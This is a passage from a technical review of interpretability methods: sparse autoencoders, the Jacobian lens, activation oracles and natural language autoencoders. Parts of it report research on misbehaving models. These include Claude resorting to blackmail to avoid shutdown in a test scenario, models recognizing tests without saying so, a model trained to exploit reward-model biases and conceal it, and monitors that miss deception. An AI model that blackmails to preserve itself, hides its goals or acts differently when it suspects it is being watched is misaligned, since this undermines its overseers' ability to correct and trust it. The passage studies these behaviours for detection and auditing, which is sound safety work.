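In these experiments, researchers proposed a higher-level variable and then looked for it in the network. A sparse dictionary might provide coarse and fine descriptions by itself if it contained a latent for "animal" as well as one for "dog". A person could then read the broad latents for an overview and the narrow ones for detail. Ordinary SAEs learn both kinds of latent, but their training objective makes the broad ones unreliable.

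### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, several narrow latents often replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, separate latents for algebra and geometry may replace a single latent for mathematics. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one of the Gemma Scope SAEs had one latent for tokens with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens with an uppercase "L". Such splitting need not do much harm, because a reader can easily find both latents and combine them.

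Absorption is harder to notice. The broad latent survives, but it stops activating wherever a certain narrow latent is active. Suppose that a model represents "animal" with the direction a and the additional fact that the animal is a dog with the direction d. Both have length one, and they are at right angles. Leaving out everything else in the text, the activation is a + d for a dog and a for any other animal. An SAE can reconstruct both activations perfectly in two ways:

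| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| What the animal latent adds | a | a |
| What the dog latent adds | d | a + d |
| Latents active on text about dogs | animal and dog | dog only |
| L1 penalty on text about dogs | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Absorption lowers the penalty because the single vector a + d has length √2, or about 1.41, while the lengths of a and d add up to 2. Absorption also helps a TopK SAE, which has no such penalty, because using one latent instead of two frees a place for another feature. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that both kinds of training favor absorption in a more general version of this example.

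The encoder can easily produce this pattern if the animal latent reads the direction a − d while still writing exactly the direction a. The latent's strength is then (a − d)·a = 1 on text about other animals and (a − d)·(a + d) = 0 on text about dogs.

Someone who looked only at the animal latent would see nothing wrong, because every passage that activated it would be about an animal and its decoder direction would be correct. If 20 of 100 passages about animals were about dogs, the latent would miss those 20, and finding them would require another way to identify passages about animals. A monitor that relied on a deception latent with the same gap could miss an entire kind of deception.

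### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues coined the term "absorption" after studying how SAEs represent the first letter of a word. First letters make a good test because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter, trained a linear probe to read the letter from the residual stream, and looked for SAE latents that also detected it.

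One latent in layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short". A latent for "short" itself activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the stream. Removing this latent affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other. When Chanin and colleagues first took the S component out of the latent's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore still using the S direction, but the SAE had included it in the latent for "short".

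They also reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the features were independent, the SAE learned a separate latent for each. When they changed one feature so that it appeared only together with another, the broader feature's latent stopped activating on inputs that contained both.

To measure absorption in real SAEs, they counted words for which the probe found the right letter, none of the letter's main latents were active, and one other latent that overlapped with the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of words the probe got right. This measure is cautious because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent is weakened but still active. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a measure of partial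 absorption and extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. When more latents could be active, the letter latents missed fewer words but activated on more wrong ones, and none of the SAEs matched the probe.

### Matryoshka SAEs

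A large dictionary covers more concepts but has more opportunities for splitting and absorption. Researchers could train several SAEs of different sizes, but they would then have to work out how the latents of one relate to those of another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the small dictionaries inside the large one, like Russian dolls. Their main SAE has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation by themselves, and so must the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. If ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, training minimizes

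‖h − ĥ_2048‖² + ‖h − ĥ_6144‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ_65536‖²

while BatchTopK limits the number of active latents.

This discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the animal latent but not the dog latent, and the activation on text about dogs is a + d. If the animal latent is active, the smallest dictionary misses only d, for a squared error of 1. If absorption keeps the animal latent inactive on this text, the smallest dictionary misses both parts, and its squared error is 2. Absorption still lets the full dictionary use one fewer active latent, but it now increases the smallest dictionary's error.

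Bussmann and colleagues saw this effect in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one activated on words about girls and women, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general one that still activated on the name.

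They then compared designs on Gemma 2 2B using *SAEBench* (2025), a public collection of tests for SAEs that includes the first-letter test. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each letter | 3 | 1 |
| Share of variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Nesting thus removed most of the absorption and splitting but made reconstruction slightly worse. The Matryoshka SAEs also isolated concepts better, in that deleting the latents for one concept did less damage to classifiers for others. Their scores mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often fell. The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

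Even a good broad latent may not be the best tool for detecting a concept that someone can name in advance. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) reports that *SAEBench* found that simple probes trained on raw activations often match or beat SAE latents when labeled examples are available. The main advantage of SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to label.

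### Explicit parents and children

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents roughly from broad to narrow but does not record that "dog" belongs under "animal". Two other designs build more of the hierarchy into the SAE.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. It picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. If the activation is 2a + d, and a and d are both in the dictionary, it first picks a, leaving d, and then picks d. What remains after each step is at right angles to the direction just chosen, so the method suits hierarchies in which broad and narrow features have perpendicular directions, while features at the same level may overlap. On artificial data with this structure, matching pursuit preserved the relations both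 within and between levels, while the other designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, failed to do so.

However, the algorithm does not prevent absorption. If the dictionary also contains the combined direction of 2a + d, that direction matches the activation better than a does, so the algorithm picks it first and no residual remains. The original study tested real activations only from vision and vision-language models. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found that, in GPT-2 small, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best of the designs compared but had more absorption and splitting than ordinary TopK SAEs.

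The Tree SAE gives latents explicit parents. A child latent can be active only when its parent is, so a dog latent placed under the animal latent can't be active in its place. But a dog latent whose only parent is the root of the tree can still be active without the animal latent. The first level of the tree must reconstruct the activation on its own, the first two levels must reconstruct it together, and so on. During training, the method periodically moves unused children to parents whose inputs still have large reconstruction errors.

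Earlier work identified a broad latent as the parent of a narrow one if the broad latent was active whenever the narrow one was. Cao and colleagues show that this check finds many false pairs. One latent responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so the check identified a latent for political parties as its child. Another latent had no clear meaning and was active on 20% of all tokens, and the check identified it as the parent of most of the narrower latents.

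They therefore trained a probe to detect the inputs that activate the child, and added the condition that the directions of both parent and child be among the five in the dictionary closest to the probe's. By this standard, Tree SAEs found substantially more true pairs than the other designs, though the comparison somewhat favors them because Cao and colleagues designed their training to satisfy the same two conditions. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka SAEs, with about as little absorption and splitting. The trees still contain some false pairs and many unused latents.

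### The limits of nesting

Nesting prevents absorption only if the broad latent belongs to a smaller dictionary than the narrow one. If "animal" and "dog" are both among the first 2,048 latents, every reconstruction that can use one can also use the other, so absorption still allows one fewer active latent, as it does in an ordinary SAE. A broad but rare concept might also enter the dictionary at the same level as its special cases.

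Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, give a mathematical account of a related problem, in which a broad latent replaces narrow ones. They also call this absorption, although it is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues described. In their model, each member of a family, such as apple, banana or pear, has the direction v + αrᵢ. The vector v is common to all fruit, rᵢ is specific to one fruit, and α sets how much the fruits differ. All these directions are at right angles. Suppose that k of the fruits appear together and each active latent costs λ. The SAE can then choose between

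- a latent for each fruit, which costs kλ and leaves no error, and
- a single latent for fruit, which costs λ and leaves an error of kα².

The single latent is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, this happens when λ is above 0.375.

The calculation changes for a Matryoshka SAE if its smallest dictionary already has a latent for v. That latent is active anyway, so a further latent for what is special about apples adds a penalty of λ and removes an error of α². It reduces the total loss only if λ is below α², or 0.25. In this model, nesting keeps the broad feature, but fine distinctions are lost sooner as λ rises. Zhang and colleagues point out that nested training does not guarantee a latent for v. The best single direction for text about fruit also contains a little of each particular fruit, so the broad latent may be slightly wrong from the start.

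In 12 of 16 settings, the formula predicted roughly when SAEs trained on artificial data would switch. The evidence from a real language model, Pythia 160M, is weaker. The preregistered test failed, and the researchers traced the failure to differences in family size. A measure they developed afterwards gave the predicted pattern on new families of words.

Another approach is to leave the dictionary flat and penalize absorption directly. C2R does this by looking at how latents behave across a whole batch of texts. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar direction and adds the penalty

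ρ² × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared strengths over the batch. Take the earlier 100 passages about animals, 20 of them about dogs. With separate latents, the part in brackets is √100 + √20, or 14.5. With absorption, the animal latent is active on 80 passages and the dog latent has strength √2 on 20, which gives √80 + √40, or 15.3. So this sum is higher with absorption, whereas the L1 penalty is lower. The factor ρ² strengthens the effect, because it is zero for the perpendicular directions a and d but one half for a and a + d.

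Jin and colleagues compared C2R with other designs, including OrtSAE, which penalizes similar directions regardless of how strongly the latents are active. Each SAE averaged 100 active latents per token. In the last column, a score of 1 means that replacing the activation with its reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

| Design | Absorption rate, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption rate, Llama 3 8B | Absorption rate, Qwen3 8B | Predictions preserved, Gemma 2 2B |
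|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.960 |

Jin and colleagues describe C2R as having the least absorption, but on Gemma and Llama the Matryoshka SAE had less. C2R's advantage is slightly better reconstruction. Qwen had hardly any absorption to remove. Their proof that the penalty discourages absorption depends on a condition that held for 88% of the absorbed pairs they checked.

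### The model's hierarchy or the method's

An SAE that must put broad latents first will produce an apparent hierarchy whether or not the model has one. Bussmann and colleagues showed that their method, the Matryoshka SAE, can recover a true hierarchy from artificial features arranged in a tree. It is less clear what the method does when the features don't form a tree. Korznikov and colleagues tested it on artificial features of this kind, and it missed almost all of them.

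If the hierarchy belonged to the model, separate training runs should also find the same one. Martin-Linares and Ling say that Matryoshka latents still vary from run to run. They tried to isolate a stable core by training an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, keeping the latents with the most influence on the model's predictions, and training again with those latents included. After seven rounds, 197 of about 65,000 latents had been selected in both of the last two. These latents remained useful, but even this overlap overstates how well independent runs would agree, because each round started with the encoder directions of the latents selected in the previous one.

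The best evidence comes from changing the model's activations. Chanin and colleagues showed that Gemma uses the broad direction for the first letter S even when the SAE has absorbed it, so that part of the hierarchy exists in the model itself. Zhang and colleagues got a less informative result when they strengthened directions for categories and for their members in Pythia 160M. Both kinds of direction made words for the category more likely, by exactly the same median amount. The directions evidently affect the model's output, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model represents the category separately from its members. Testing that would require the kind of swap used to test other higher-level variables.

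### Averaging over a whole turn

A description can also be coarse in time. An SAE with 128 active latents per token produces 64,000 activations for a 500-token reply, and many of them concern spelling or grammar. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) note in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary SAEs often recover only concepts tied to particular tokens or short stretches of text. To address this, they train SAEs so that some latents tend to have similar strengths on neighboring tokens.

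Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, go further and summarize a whole turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. They average the residual stream over the turn's T tokens,

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)/T

and train an SAE to reconstruct the average. The 500-token reply then has about 128 active latents in total. Details that change from token to token largely cancel out, while anything that persists through the turn, such as its topic or tone, remains.

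They tested the method on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. In one example, the model wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had an active latent for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. The researchers picked this example by hand because it showed the contrast well.

A broader test gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the labels of the most active latents in each of 2,000 turns. For the ordinary SAE, each turn's list ranked latents by their highest strength on any token. Claude judged the turn-averaged list the more complete description 77% of the time according to Anthropic's preliminary summary, and 79.7% according to the full paper. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the labels alone, it succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary latents and 74% with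 the turn-averaged ones. Averaging removes the specific words and phrases that make a text easiest to recognize.

The preference for turn-averaged latents may come partly from how the researchers labeled them. They based the labels for turn-averaged latents on whole turns and the labels for ordinary latents on passages with individual tokens marked, so the turn-averaged labels would naturally sound more like summaries. The gap was smaller on a measure of coverage that compared labels with a summary of the turn numerically, without a judge. Turn-averaged latents scored 0.663 and ordinary latents 0.617.

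### What the average loses

Averaging over a turn can give a weak feature that persists more weight than a strong one that is brief. A feature with strength 0.5 on every token of a 500-token turn contributes 0.5 to the average, while a feature with strength 10 on a single token contributes only 0.02. A brief sign of deception could therefore disappear. Averaging also removes the order of events. If a reply begins with a refusal and ends by complying, the average may show both but not which came first. Finally, averaging gives every token the same weight, although models sometimes gather information at particular tokens. The activation at a period, for example, can summarize the sentence before it.

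A turn-averaged SAE cannot recover this information by reading individual tokens. Der and colleagues measured reconstruction error as a share of the activation's squared length, so an SAE that always output zero would score 1:

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The nested SAE adapts the Matryoshka idea by training half of its latents to reconstruct the turn's average and all of them together to reconstruct each token. It does nearly as well as the specialist on both tasks, but the judge preferred its latents for completeness in only 32% of comparisons, and they were also worse than the ordinary latents for identifying the right turn. So one dictionary can reconstruct activations at both the turn and token levels without giving the best description at either.

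The coarser grain makes attribution graphs much smaller. A graph of a conversation with ten turns and 250 tokens, using four layers, has about 5,000 possible nodes instead of 128,000. The researchers built one for a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a request, then complied, and finally started repeating itself. They traced the repetition back to a latent for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to latents for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. A graph built from ordinary latents led instead to chemical names and JSON, a data format.

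That account is easier to follow, but not necessarily more accurate. When Der and colleagues changed latents in 300 other conversations, the link strengths in turn-averaged graphs matched the observed effects less well than those in graphs built from ordinary or nested latents. The match also got worse as conversations got longer, although long conversations are where a compact graph would be most useful.

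## Putting whole internal states into words

Even a dictionary of turn averages describes an internal state as a list of parts, which a reader then has to interpret together. Other methods translate an activation directly into words. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of words, an activation oracle answers a question about the activation, and a natural language autoencoder writes a short description of it.

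### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to translate the outputs of neurons. A transformer ends with a fixed matrix, W_U, that turns the last vector in the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older tool, the logit lens, applies this matrix to vectors from earlier layers. This works well near the end of the network but poorly further back, where the same concept may have a different direction. The J-lens converts the earlier vector into the last layer's representation before applying W_U.

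The conversion uses derivatives. Take a vector h_t at position t, and the last layer's vector at the same or a later position t′. The Jacobian matrix gives the change in each number of the second vector for a tiny change in each number of the first. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over many pairs of positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

Any activation h from that layer then gets a score for every token:

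scores = W_U norm(J h)

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. Each row of W_U J is a direction in the earlier layer that tends to make one token more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

The averaging is meant to separate a concept from its use in a particular context. Strengthening a direction for France might make "Paris" more likely in a question about capitals and "French" more likely in a question about languages. Over many texts, these effects should mostly average out, while the tendency to produce the word "France" remains.

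The tuned lens, another earlier method, trains a matrix to predict the model's final output from a middle layer. On questions that take several steps, it tends to produce the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. Neel Nanda explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that a matrix trained this way picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept, including conclusions that the model only reaches in later layers. A derivative, by contrast, measures only the effect of a tiny change in the activations. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout, and attributes the difference between them to nonlinearity and to activations that are not normally distributed.

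The J-lens can reveal steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" is among the top words in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21, 42 and the answer, 49, reach the top at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

### The workspace claim

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that many specialized processes in the brain work separately, and that information becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that language models have something that works similarly, which they call the J-space. They take no position on whether it involves any experience. The J-space consists of the states that can be produced by adding together positive amounts of a few J-lens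 directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of activation variance, and it has meaningful content only from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end.

The main evidence comes from swapping one word's direction for another's. If an activation contains 0.8 of the direction for "spider" and 0.1 of the direction for "ant", the swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer to a question about the number of legs then changes from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

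These swaps show that the J-lens directions matter, but another representation of "spider" might matter just as much. To check, the researchers derived concept directions without the lens, by averaging activations, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately:

| What the researchers swapped | The new item enters the top five when the model names its choice | The new answer comes first on two-step questions |
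|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept direction | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the concept directions' variance in the naming test and 10 to 15% in the reasoning test. The remainder also seems to work mostly through the J-space, because its success rates fell to zero in the naming test and 6% in the reasoning test when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents at their original values.

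A shared workspace should also serve many purposes at once. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when applied at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

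Some processing bypasses the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position also affected some tasks much more than others. In its heaviest form, it reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected multiple-choice tests or sentiment classification.

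The naming test is the weakest part of this evidence, because the researchers chose the J-lens directions for their influence on which words the model produces. The reasoning test is better, because "ant" is not the answer to a question about legs. Swapping the middle step also took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8". Nanda finds the reasoning experiments compelling, but he regards the J-lens as a crude approximation to a real working memory and expects it to miss some concepts and falsely report others.

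Nanda is more cautious about an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Early in the prompt, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for such words reduced the share of responses that called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%, and raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda points out that removing a word's direction also makes the word harder to write. A model that never writes "this is a test" may then reason differently, regardless of what it represented earlier.

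### Limits of the lens and the J++ version

The J-lens can name only concepts that have their own token. For example, "prompt injection", an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input, appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) develops readings for longer phrases. But even a complete vocabulary would leave out the relations between concepts, since the words "Alice", "Bob" and "lend" do not show who lent something to whom.

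A word's appearance in the lens also doesn't show that it belongs to the J-space. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) compared how highly concepts ranked in the lens with their amounts in the sparse combination that defines the J-space. The two had a rank correlation of only 0.24, and the amount was exactly zero in 90.9% of the activations.

Nanda and two colleagues reproduced several of the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to compute the Jacobians. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports worse results for that much older and smaller model. On one measure, the logit lens did better than the J-lens in all 11 layers. Small models may lack a rich workspace, or the J-lens may read them badly. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large production models and don't know how the J-space depends on model size.

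In October 2026, Anthropic published the J++ lens, an improved version of the J-lens by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. The original method gives every starting position equal weight in the average, although some contribute very noisy derivatives. The new one sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and learns how to weight them. In practice, the weights mostly discard bad clusters. The J++ lens also takes its derivatives by relevance propagation, the technique behind RelP, and filters out spurious tokens. In the developers' tests, it found intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than the J-lens. Its readings are less noisy, but it still applies a single matrix at each layer and reads out single tokens, so it does not show relations between concepts.

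### Asking questions about activations

A language model can express relations in full sentences, so another approach is to train one to read activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study and fine-tune it to answer questions such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the copy's second layer, the method adds the activation v to the placeholder's own vector h:

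h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so the oracle can read activations from different layers without further adjustment.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about instructions that the model had received earlier, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In a third group, it predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the activations, a task that needs no human labels because any text supplies the answers.

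The hardest tests involved secrets that were absent from the text. Other researchers had trained 20 models to play Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. For models with hidden instructions, it found the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models, so it could not have memorized these secrets. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that used only the model's text did better.

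Other tests are easier to pass for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and bases its answer on that text. The answer may be correct, but anyone with the transcript could have given it. Answers can also be too vague to be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

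The question can influence an oracle's answer. Asking whether a model represents its situation as a test introduces the idea of a test, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks about "evaluation or deployment" in both orders and averages the results. A negative answer is also hard to interpret, because fine-tuning can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that such a concept may still be present in the activation.

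### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe activations without being asked a question, because a researcher who does not know what to look for cannot ask the right one. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but uses English text in place of the active latents.

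A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to produce the original activation. If z is the description of the activation h, training minimizes the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the reconstructor and every activation has length one.

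Both copies need initial training before they can learn together. A language model that has never received an activation as a token responds with nonsense, and the output of some early runs became garbled even while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read thousands of text fragments and list what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries.

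The verbalizer and the reconstructor then train together. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly to reduce the error. The verbalizer's weights affect the error only through the words it chooses, so it learns by reinforcement. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to lower errors more likely. A penalty keeps its writing from drifting too far from its original style.

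The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is zero for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation and one for a perfect reconstruction. The share was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

To test whether the descriptions had also become more informative, they used five prediction tasks in which they knew what the activation should contain. Scores improved during training for all three models tested, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on classifying properties of a text. Opus 4.6 had the worst reconstruction but the best scores on four of the five tasks, so the share of variance explained is a poor guide when comparing NLAs for different models. A model that read the original text would also do well on all five tasks, so they measure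 progress in training more than any advantage over reading the transcript.

A stronger test is to edit the description and check the effect on the model. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and ended it with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

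This is good evidence that the description captured a plan, but it supports only the part of the description that the researchers edited. The same description quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Because this line was in both versions, its effect would largely cancel when the researchers took the difference.

### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Long before the model used the other language, the NLA descriptions mentioned it and suggested that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. This finding is stronger confirmation of the descriptions than any score, because the training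 data existed independently of the NLA.

They also measured evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents its situation as a test. A model might behave well in a safety test because it has recognized the test, without saying so. For each transcript, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if a grader flagged any of them. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these ten, the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

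The researchers used real coding sessions as a noise floor, and the grader flagged 2 of the 50 (4%). A sample this small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so results just over 5% are weak evidence, while 26% is well above the floor. Small errors also add up, because a transcript is counted if the description of any one of its 50 sampled tokens is flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently of the others, it would flag about 5% of all transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the measure as useful for comparisons, not as the probability the model assigns to being in a test. The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail scenario, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, because most of the sampled tokens were far from the mention.

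They checked the measure in two further ways. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it.

However, the verbalizer is also a copy of Claude, so it could infer from signs of an artificial scenario that the text comes from a test, even if the original model had not. The first check does not rule this out, because more realistic prompts would also give the verbalizer less reason to suspect a test. The second check shows that the verbalizer responds to a direction for being tested, but not that it was responding to this direction in the unmodified transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer given only one activation has little material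 for such inferences.

### The auditing game

In a separate test, an AI agent had to discover the hidden goal of a deliberately misaligned model. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, it habitually added chocolate to recipes. The agent succeeded if it traced such habits to the model's knowledge of the biases.

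Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs won between 12% and 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools, including SAEs. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They gave no benefit when agents could search only the first stage of that data, because the fictional study was then easy to find. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents discovered.

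This verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so information about the fictional study was already in its weights. Its output might have come from that information instead of from the activation. This is less likely because a second NLA for the same model, trained on activations from a later layer, did not mention reward models, although its verbalizer should have had the same information in its weights. Earlier work had also found a feature for reward-model bias in the earlier layer but not in later ones.

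Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoided the problem by examining fine-tuned Taboo players with NLAs built for the original models, so the verbalizers' own weights contained no information about the secret words. The researchers gave the verbalizer the difference between the two models' activations and recovered the secret word for most players.

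### Why a false description can reconstruct well

The training objective rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true. Text can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what it does, just as a nickname can identify a person without describing them. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this distinction in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

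Identifying an activation also requires little information. A similar method by Chalnev, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses, produced descriptions that picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Choosing one item from 1,000 requires only about 10 bits of information, far less than a paragraph can hold, so a description can pick out the right activation and still include many false statements. Linear probes were still better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

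In the extreme case, the two copies could share a secret code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information appears to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text. But false statements can also help reconstruction. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not include, yet the name still pointed the reconstructor towards Korean history. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction most, followed by deleting false claims related to the subject, then unrelated false claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes a case in which reconstruction depends on false wording.

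True information, however, sometimes earns no reward. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example with four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out half of them. But the average of right and left is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor has no better guess than before. For any guess of length one, the expected squared error is 2 with or without the description.

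Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the noisy copy lies between the directions right and up, the word "horizontal" is useful because it rules out up. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims. It still rewards a description for predicting the activation, so it can also reward false statements.

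### How often the descriptions are wrong

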